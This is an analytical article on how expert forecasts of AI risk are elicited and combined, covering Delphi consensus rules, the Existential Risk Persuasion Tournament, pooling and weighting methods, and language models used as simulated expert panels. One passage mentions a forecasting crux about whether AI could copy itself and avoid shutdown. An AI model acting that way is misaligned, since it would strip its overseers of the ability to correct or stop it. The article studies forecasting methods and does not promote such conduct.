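The panel also rated seven groups, such as AI developers and users, on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. The scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely vulnerable or primarily responsible). Panellists rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy in the same way.

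The paper's methods section defines consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it. However, a supplement gives the second threshold as 50%, and the charts mark every item that meets the 90% requirement, whether or not it meets the second. It is therefore not entirely clear which rule produced the paper's consensus figures.

When the panel rated the vulnerability of the seven groups, it reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. They call their consensus rule conservative and say items meeting it reflect genuine agreement.

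But consensus is easier to reach at the end of the scale. If the median is 5, at least half of the ratings must be 5, because no higher rating exists. With a median of 3, the share of 3s can be much smaller. If equal numbers of panelists chose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median would be 3, but only 20% of the ratings would be 3s.

The same underlying disagreement can therefore pass at one point on the scale and fail at another. Suppose experts' private judgements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and each reports the nearest whole number from 1 to 5.

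| | Judgements centred on 3 | Judgements centred on 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the median | 38% | 69% |
| Ratings within one point of it | 87% | 93% |
| Consensus | No | Yes |

Anyone whose private judgement is above 5 has to answer 5, so the ratings vary less than the judgements do. Under the full rule, judgements centred on 5 can have a standard deviation of up to 1.17 points and still produce consensus, compared with 0.59 for judgements centred on 3. If only the 90% requirement applies, the limit for judgements centred on 3 rises to 0.91, which is still lower than the limit for those centred on 5.

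The end of the scale could therefore explain much of the gap between 81% and 14%, but the published percentages are not enough to determine exactly how much. Some medians of 3 may come from real splits, with some experts choosing 1 or 2 and others 4 or 5. Researchers could compare the spread in the middle of the scale with the spread at the end by using a model like V-Dem's, which estimates the judgements behind the ratings.

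### Did the panel change its mind?

A Delphi study has several rounds so that panellists can revise their answers, and it should report how those answers change. Saeri and colleagues report final results, but neither their paper nor its supplements show how many panellists revised their ratings, which way the ratings moved or whether the spread narrowed. MIT's *Severity & Concern* page describes interactive charts by risk, level of harm and scenario, but none by round.

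The comments in the supplements show that some panellists changed their ratings. One had thought schools were minimally vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems. After reading other comments, this panellist changed the rating to "highly vulnerable", pointing out that students and teachers already use many AI tools and that schools hold sensitive records. This looks like learning, because the panellist gave a specific reason for the new rating.

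Other panelists knew that they were in the minority and kept their ratings. One rated governments and regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come to court. Another thought that the group had confused companies that build AI models with companies that deploy them. In both cases, the feedback showed that panelists disagreed about what the question meant, which a clearer definition might have resolved.

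The comments can't show which reaction was more common, because the researchers chose them for being clear, concrete and representative of recurring arguments, not as a random sample of decisions to revise.

The survey's design may also have discouraged revision. To save time, the researchers filled in each panellist's earlier answers in the later rounds. Panellists could leave these as they were, so an unchanged rating might reflect conviction, fatigue or lack of time. The supplements give examples of feedback on vulnerability for rounds 2 and 3, but on severity only for round 3. Panellists may therefore have had only one chance to revise their estimates of catastrophe after seeing the group's.

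### When panellists leave

Dropouts can create agreement even if nobody changes an answer. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the other two put it at 60%. If the two dissenters find the feedback frustrating and leave, the average falls from 20% to 10% and the remaining experts agree perfectly.

In the study of 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues don't compare the ratings of those who left with the ratings of those who stayed. For each risk, the published number of raters matches the number of panellists, out of all 272, who claimed expertise in it. This suggests that the researchers kept the early ratings of people who left, which would prevent departures from creating a false consensus. But the results would then combine some first impressions with reconsidered answers.

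Leaving those people out could have noticeably changed the average. If the 214 people who finished put a risk at 20% on average and the other 58 put it at 5%, the average for the whole panel would be about 17%. Organisers can check for such a difference by comparing the first-round answers of people who left and people who stayed. To measure how far opinion moved, they should compare rounds using only the people who answered in both.

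Many panellists became co-authors of the paper, which may have encouraged them to finish. Far more people were missing from the start, since 663 of the 826 invited experts did not complete the survey. Keeping every panellist to the end would not have corrected for their absence.

### Nine experts on ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol with a much smaller panel for SaferAI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The panel studied ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment.

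The experts estimated how access to AI would change factors such as the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers defined the AI's capability by the hardest task it could solve on a test of hacking skills. An expert might have to estimate the chance of writing working malware with an AI that could solve this task but nothing harder.

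The full model has ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability. An expert who answered IDEA's four questions for all 50 combinations would give 200 numbers in each round. The researchers reduced the work by skipping factors that already had a probability of at least 85% without AI. Experts made their first estimates in their own time, discussed them in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and then made a second set of estimates alone.

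The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues suggest that this partly reflects real uncertainty about how an AI's success on a hard test would affect crime, but they also point out that probabilities cannot exceed 100%. If an attack step already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can raise that by at most 40 percentage points. Quantities have no similar limit, so one expert can predict twice as many attackers while another predicts fifty times as many.

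Small gaps between probabilities near 0% or 100% can still matter, so comparing probabilities as log odds and quantities on a log scale would show more fairly where the experts disagreed most.

The researchers also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. An expert who knows that colleagues with the same information disagree might reasonably become less certain. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between range width and distance from the average. The mean correlation was 0.38, but individual correlations varied from 0.08 (almost no relation) to 0.80 (a close relation).

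A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert was overconfident. Someone with better information may be right to give a narrow range far from everyone else's, and Murray and colleagues note that the whole group could be wrong. They measured width as the highest value minus the lowest, without adjusting for how confident the expert was in the range. They also don't mention putting the factors on a common scale. Estimates of damage in dollars have wider ranges and lie farther from the average than probabilities do, so mixing the two could produce a positive correlation by itself.

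Two unusual answers suggest that some misunderstandings went uncorrected. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability on one factor. Both answers may have been deliberate, but the workshop was an opportunity to ask the experts about them. Murray and colleagues don't compare the results of the two rounds, so readers cannot tell how much the discussion changed the estimates.

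### Does convergence improve accuracy?

There is limited evidence that revision makes estimates more accurate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* cites a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues in which IDEA discussions made experts' answers more accurate. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of risk-assessment methods from other industries, found what seemed to be only one study of Delphi's accuracy on predictions that take many years to check. It describes the method as potentially fairly accurate but warns against taking the results at face value, especially for unprecedented events.

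When experts revise their answers, those answers can become more accurate on average while the panel's published estimate becomes less accurate. Suppose the true probability of an event is 30%, and three experts first say 10%, 20% and 60%. Their average is exactly right, although their individual answers are wrong by 20 points on average. After seeing one another's estimates, they all settle on 20%. Each answer is now wrong by 10 points, and so is the average.

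A general equation explains this result:

average squared error of the experts = squared error of their average + variance of their answers

Between the first and second rounds, the experts' average squared error falls from 467 to 100, the squared error of the group's average rises from 0 to 100, and the variance of the estimates falls from 467 to 0. Because convergence reduces the variance, it can make the typical expert more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. An organisation that plans to publish the average should test whether the average itself improves between rounds.

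Such a test needs questions whose answers will soon be known. A cyber panel could predict how many ransomware attacks a public database will record in the next three months, using the same rounds as for its long-term estimates. Poor predictions would be a good reason to doubt that the panel can predict a catastrophe in 2030, though accurate ones wouldn't prove that it can.

An experiment could also help separate learning from conformity. The organisers would randomly show some experts only the group's numbers and others only the written reasons, with estimates removed. If the experts who saw only numbers moved just as far towards the majority as the others, they did so without learning anyone's arguments. This would suggest conformity but not prove it, since it can be rational to give some weight to colleagues' opinions without knowing their reasons.

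Large panels allow another check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The organisers could randomly divide 272 experts into two panels that never see each other's feedback, as in the NeurIPS experiment with two committees. If each panel converged but their final averages differed by more than chance would explain, the outcome would depend partly on whose comments the experts happened to read.

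## How separate probability forecasts are combined

After a Delphi panel finishes revising its estimates, the organisers still have a separate probability from each expert. Readers usually want a single probability, and the choice of rule for combining the experts' estimates can make the result several times larger or smaller.

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The simplest rule is the mean:

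mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* = 76.1% / 5 = 15.2%

The median is the middle forecast, 5%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 20% becomes 0.25 and 50% becomes 1. It then multiplies the odds together and takes the *n*th root:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) = 0.042

Converting back with *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*) gives about 4.0%, so the same five forecasts can produce a headline figure of 15% or 4%, depending on how they are combined.

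The rules also respond differently when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 15.2% | 5% | 1.7% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts. The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of its 15.2 percentage points, and it would barely change if the most sceptical expert said one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand. The same change would greatly lower the geometric mean of odds, which falls to zero if anyone answers 0%. This sensitivity is a serious weakness in forecasts of rare events, because people rarely have good reasons for choosing between two such tiny probabilities.

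Each rule suits a different explanation of why the experts disagree. If one of the five has the right picture of AI risk and nobody knows which, each has a one-in-five chance of being right and the overall probability is the mean. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five have seen the same evidence and their log odds scatter randomly around the right answer. Using the median requires little more than assuming that errors in either direction are equally common. Extreme answers have little effect on it, but it doesn't reflect how far the other experts are from the middle.

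### When experts know different things

None of these averages works well when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and each of two analysts finds a different, independent clue that multiplies the odds by four. Both analysts forecast 80%, so any average of their forecasts is also 80%. But someone who had both clues would multiply the odds by four twice, to 16 to 1, and forecast about 94%.

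Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled forecast further from the starting point:

extremized odds = *o*₀ × (pooled odds / *o*₀)^*a*

Here *o*₀ is the odds before anyone looked at the evidence. If the experts share all their evidence, *a* should be 1, which leaves the geometric mean of odds unchanged. If their evidence is completely independent, *a* should equal the number of experts. In practice, organisers choose a value in between, ideally one that worked well on earlier questions.

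Many versions of the rule start from 50%. With *a* = 1.5, that would cut the five experts' pooled forecast from 4.0% to 0.9%. With a starting point of 1%, the same correction would raise the forecast to 7.9%, because the experts' evidence would then have moved them upwards. Nobody knows the right starting point for an unprecedented event, so extremizing could move the forecast in the wrong direction. Treating the five experts as fully independent would be even worse, because with a starting point of 50% it would give a chance of about one in 7.5 million, far below even the most sceptical expert's forecast. Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers and often know each other, which is a reason to keep *a* close to 1.

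Averaging can also turn calibrated forecasts into a miscalibrated one. Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, give an example with two calibrated doctors and three equally common types of patient. One doctor cannot distinguish types A and B, so gives both a 30% chance of having a disease, and gives type C 70%. The other recognises type A, at 10%, but gives both B and C 60%. The average forecast for type A is therefore 20%, although only 10% of those patients have the disease.

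Suppose two calibrated doctors forecast an outcome for three equally common types of patient. One doctor says 10% for type A and 60% for types B and C. The other says 30% for A and B, and 70% for C. Together, these forecasts are enough to work out the true rates. A is 10% and C is 70%, and B must be 50% for A and B to average 30%. The mean of the doctors' forecasts is wrong for all three types, at 20% for A, 45% for B and 65% for C. But finding the true rates requires knowing what each doctor says about each type of patient and how common the types are. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

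### Weights from a track record

Another approach is to give better forecasters more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, the classical model, for expert estimates of uncertain quantities. Experts first answer a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance respectively that the true answer lies below it. These values create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

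The calibration score measures how surprising the expert's actual results would be if the stated probabilities were right:

*C* = *P*(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*))

*N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of answers that landed in a bin, *p* is the share expected there, and Σ sums over the four bins. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is 1 when *s* and *p* match perfectly and close to 0 when they match very poorly.

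Calibration alone would reward experts who give safe but uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, it is:

*I* = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *r*)

Here *r* is the share of the whole plausible range that a bin covers. Narrow ranges score higher. The model averages *I* over the questions and gives each expert a weight proportional to *C* × *I*, or no weight if *C* is below a chosen cut-off.

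Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions about quantities between 0 and 100, and each expert's ranges all look like the one shown here.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high values | 20, 50, 80 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in the four bins | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Share of the weight | 93% | 7% |

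Expert 2's ranges are much more informative, but the true value fell outside them on 8 of 20 questions, when about 2 would be expected. The penalty for overconfidence outweighs the reward for precision, and a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude Expert 2.

The classical model combines whole distributions, but weights can change a pool of simple probabilities just as much. If the five experts' weights were 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%, with the most sceptical expert first, the weighted mean of their forecasts would be 4.8%. Reversing the weights would raise it to 27.1%.

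Weights based on experts' answers to seed questions are only as good as those questions. For a panel on ransomware, organisers could ask about past attack figures that the experts have not seen. Human extinction has no past cases to ask about, so the weights would have to come from a different kind of question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one of the obstacles to using Bayesian networks to model risk.

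### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect short-term and long-term forecasting in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October, before the release of ChatGPT, and involved 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants forecast both short-term events and disasters as late as 2100. Over four stages, they worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts.

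The organisers could not score forecasts for 2100, so they paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results for all causes together. The last row adds the tournament's medians for AI alone.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
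|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and the AI question counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views during months of debate.

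Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. One suggested explanation is that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. The very worried participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

Another explanation is that the debate was poor. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges, hasty notes and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. A commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the best advocates for some arguments may have left.

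The experts were also not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. Part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore come from how worried their members already were about AI.

Forecasters earned bonuses for predicting other people's forecasts, and their accuracy at this may be a substitute for a track record. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises the results, reporting that the best fifth of superforecasters at predicting others' forecasts put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predict others well plausibly understand their opponents' arguments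 best, which would favour the lower estimates.

That inference is weak because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone whose own view is close to the group's median will therefore predict the median well without understanding anyone's argument. The superforecasters were also no better than the experts at predicting experts. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

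### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the organisers could compare forecasters' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

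Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The four results below are scores on three language model tests and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
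| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each row and multiplying the four results gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, if the four questions are treated as independent tests. But the questions are closely related, since faster progress in language models would raise all the scores together. If they amount to a single test, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1. These results are some evidence that the experts understood AI progress better than the superforecasters did in 2022. Whether that progress leads to extinction is a separate question, which also depends on politics, weapons and how people respond.

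Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect too little change cannot explain both errors.

The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

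The organisers had also hoped to use accuracy on the short-term questions to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. They found no significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk, so short-term accuracy gives no reason to favour either the low or the high estimates.

### Eight weeks on one disagreement

For a smaller, narrower follow-up in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups worked together to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

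The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports forecasts of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to the concerned group's change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

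Poor engagement is a less convincing explanation this time, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. The researchers give an example of a useful one. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks the crux event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate would fall to 6.2%, and if not, it would rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal the present estimate:

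0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

This equation limits how much agreement participants can expect from resolving a crux. A participant who expects, on average, to lower their estimate after learning the answer should lower it now. Two people can still expect to move closer together if they disagree about how likely the crux event is, because each expects the other to be surprised.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

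The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Both groups also thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how fast these changes will happen and how hard it would be for even a very capable AI to kill everyone.

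The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap does not measure how much experts disagree in general. With a panel this divided, the combined forecast depends heavily on the pooling rule. The mean of the two final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%. The median of a panel like this depends mainly on which side has more members, and adding a few people to one side could move it from well below 1% to more than 10%.

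### Monthly forecasts since 2025

Forecasts from a one-off tournament become dated quickly because AI changes so fast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's current project, which surveys computer scientists, economists, other AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month.

The ninth wave ran in May and June 2026 and asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities:

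| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Separate scenarios help show where experts disagree. Two experts who accept every number in the table will still give different overall probabilities if they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about smaller disasters. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster estimated 70%. The public's median was 35%.

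Different definitions of catastrophe may explain much of the apparent conflict between these figures and the 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study. The Delphi figure was a mean, and the study counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about harm events uses the same dollar threshold, but a far lower one for deaths. Its experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happens by then, a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031, which is close to the Delphi figure.

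The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale up to 10 where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares only people who answered both times, so dropouts cannot explain the change. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Nine months of news apparently did more to bring the groups together than four months of debate had in 2022, although the 2022 debate was about AI's danger rather than its importance.

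Forecasters may still be underestimating AI. In the same survey wave, they predicted the longest software task that the best AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

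The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, focused on benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. These forecasts are compatible with the previous wave's 10% chance of catastrophe, because a median forecast gives little information about outcomes that the forecaster considers possible but unlikely.

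### What the wording changes

The largest surveys of AI researchers show how much a forecast can depend on the question. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2022 and 2023, and published the 2023 survey in 2025. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat it as the most recent large expert survey as of early 2026 in their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

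In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines to outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues interpret the second question as covering economic deployment as well as capability. That would justify some delay, but 69 years is a long time for employers not to adopt machines that outperform humans at every task.

Asking about the same milestone in different ways also shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years. The estimate of when machines will outperform humans at every task had moved 13 years earlier since 2022, a change of about the same size. Comparing the two surveys is still informative if both used the same mix of questions.

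Estimates of small probabilities may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey connected with the Persuasion Tournament, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about one in 15 million when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", after seeing examples of very unlikely events. The format and the examples changed together, so the survey cannot show which mattered more. In the discussion of the tournament's results, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who know the subject or are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect on the public would change estimates by a factor of several thousand.

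Some forecasting questions are about other people's opinions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks when more than half of its own members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which gives the organisers a clear way to settle the answer. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will agree expects no majority, so their 30% is not a probability that the technology will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report after a critic found an error connected with this kind of question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

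### Whose forecasts should count more

Past accuracy is a reasonable basis for weighting forecasters on short-term questions. If a panel makes monthly predictions about cybercrime, organisers can score hundreds of answers, adjust the weights and check whether the weighted forecast beats an unweighted median. Each new question will resemble the last, and a forecaster whose method stops working will soon get less weight.

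Forecasts of rare and distant events are hard to check against outcomes. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. If humanity survives, that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03 (99.62% divided by 97%). With 100 similar and independent risks, the experts' forecasts would imply about three disasters and the superforecasters' fewer than one, so the number of disasters would begin to show which group was more accurate. But there is only one such risk to observe, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction occurred.

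Short-term scores may also reward the wrong skill. Many of the tournament's resolved questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or figures that changed slowly, which is partly why the no-change rule did so well. A forecaster who assumes that next year will resemble this one is often right, but will miss the year when something unprecedented happens.

Those who favour superforecasters argue that extinction depends both on AI and on how governments, armies and ordinary people would respond, and that AI researchers have no special knowledge of those responses. Superforecasters have tested their judgement on many subjects, and unlike many AI safety researchers, they did not choose a career because they were worried about one risk.

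Supporters of the experts reply that generalists usually look for similar past events, and advanced AI has few. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, which drove many large mammals to extinction, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. A record of predicting elections does not show which comparison is better. The experts were also less surprised than the generalists by AI's progress after 2022.

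The evidence so far does not justify giving either group a large weight. They were equally accurate overall, the experts' advantage on AI rests on a few related questions, and neither result was correlated with views about long-term risk. Weighting the two groups equally, rather than weighting individuals equally, would at least stop the combined forecast from depending on how many people the organisers recruited from each group. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which will allow a test of forecasts made eight years ahead. The accuracy of language models' forecasts can also be checked only on questions that have been answered.

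Others doubt that a better weighting scheme is the right goal. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts when choosing which scenarios to prepare for, without relying on a precise probability. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration took a similar view, and one considered even a 1% risk high.

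When a decision does depend on a threshold, the choice of pooling rule deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of experts. For example, a regulator might have to act when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. The five forecasts at the start of this section exceed that threshold when pooled by the mean, but not when pooled by the median or the geometric mean of odds. The regulator should choose the rule before seeing the forecasts and publish the individual answers so others can check whether another rule would have changed the decision.

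## How language models perform as raters

SaferAI's ransomware study took weeks or months of work from its nine experts, and it covered only one of the nine cyberattack scenarios that SaferAI modelled. Language models can produce thousands of estimates with little human work, and researchers now use them as raters in two ways. One is to simulate a panel by giving one model several personas, each describing a different expert, and collecting an estimate from each. The other is to give a model a rubric and a document, such as a company's annual report, and ask it for scores.

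### Five personas and nine experts

Murray and colleagues ran five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that Anthropic has since replaced. Each prompt described a cybersecurity expert and gave the level of risk without AI. The model then had to break a hacking task into steps and estimate how much an AI that could solve the task would help criminals.

For the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound because SaferAI multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. If a simulated panel gave the same chance of success as the human experts but was 50% lower on each of the three quantities, its total would be an eighth of theirs.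 In SaferAI's results, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

The model sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which is inconsistent because it was told in the prompt that the imagined AI could also solve every easier task. The human experts' estimates rose more steadily, but the experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged this pattern. Murray and colleagues also suggest that the model's judgement of some tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than their own ranking.

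The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues note that this could mean real agreement or just a lack of diversity among the personas.

SaferAI also used the model for scenarios that no human panel had estimated. In two of them, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies, the model's estimates implied that current AI reduces the expected damage. Its explanations described AI tools as hindering attackers and potentially misleading them. One human expert checked all the model's estimates for implausible values, but this is a weaker test than comparison with a second panel's independent estimates.

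### Questions with known answers

*Scalable Delphi*, released in February 2026 and later revised, tests simulated panels on questions with known answers. Its main models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded. The researchers used three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They gave five personas the results of every agent but one, hid that agent's success rate, and asked them to estimate it.

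The panels' average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing the average of the other agents would have given errors of 12 to 20 points. Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the main models. A third, Llama 4 Maverick, did noticeably worse on one benchmark.

When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared, and on two benchmarks the correlation between estimates and true values became negative. The models therefore relied heavily on information about which AI systems are strong. Using this information is sensible, but it made the test easier than most questions about AI risk, because the hidden figure usually lay within the range of the visible ones. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown to the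 panel. Forecasts of future AI risk often require this kind of extrapolation.

*Scalable Delphi* also repeats three studies of human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated the chance that criminals with AI help could write working malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. Agreement was worse on the distant future. In a study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, the two models' median estimates for 2300 under high warming differed by a factor of 2.6.

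In the third study, SaferAI's ransomware panel, GPT-5.1 stayed fairly close to the human experts on the number of attackers and attacks, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates for more capable AI. SaferAI's simulated panel had given estimates that were too low, so raising every model's estimates would not correct them. The two projects are not fully independent, since Mario Fritz is an author of both papers.

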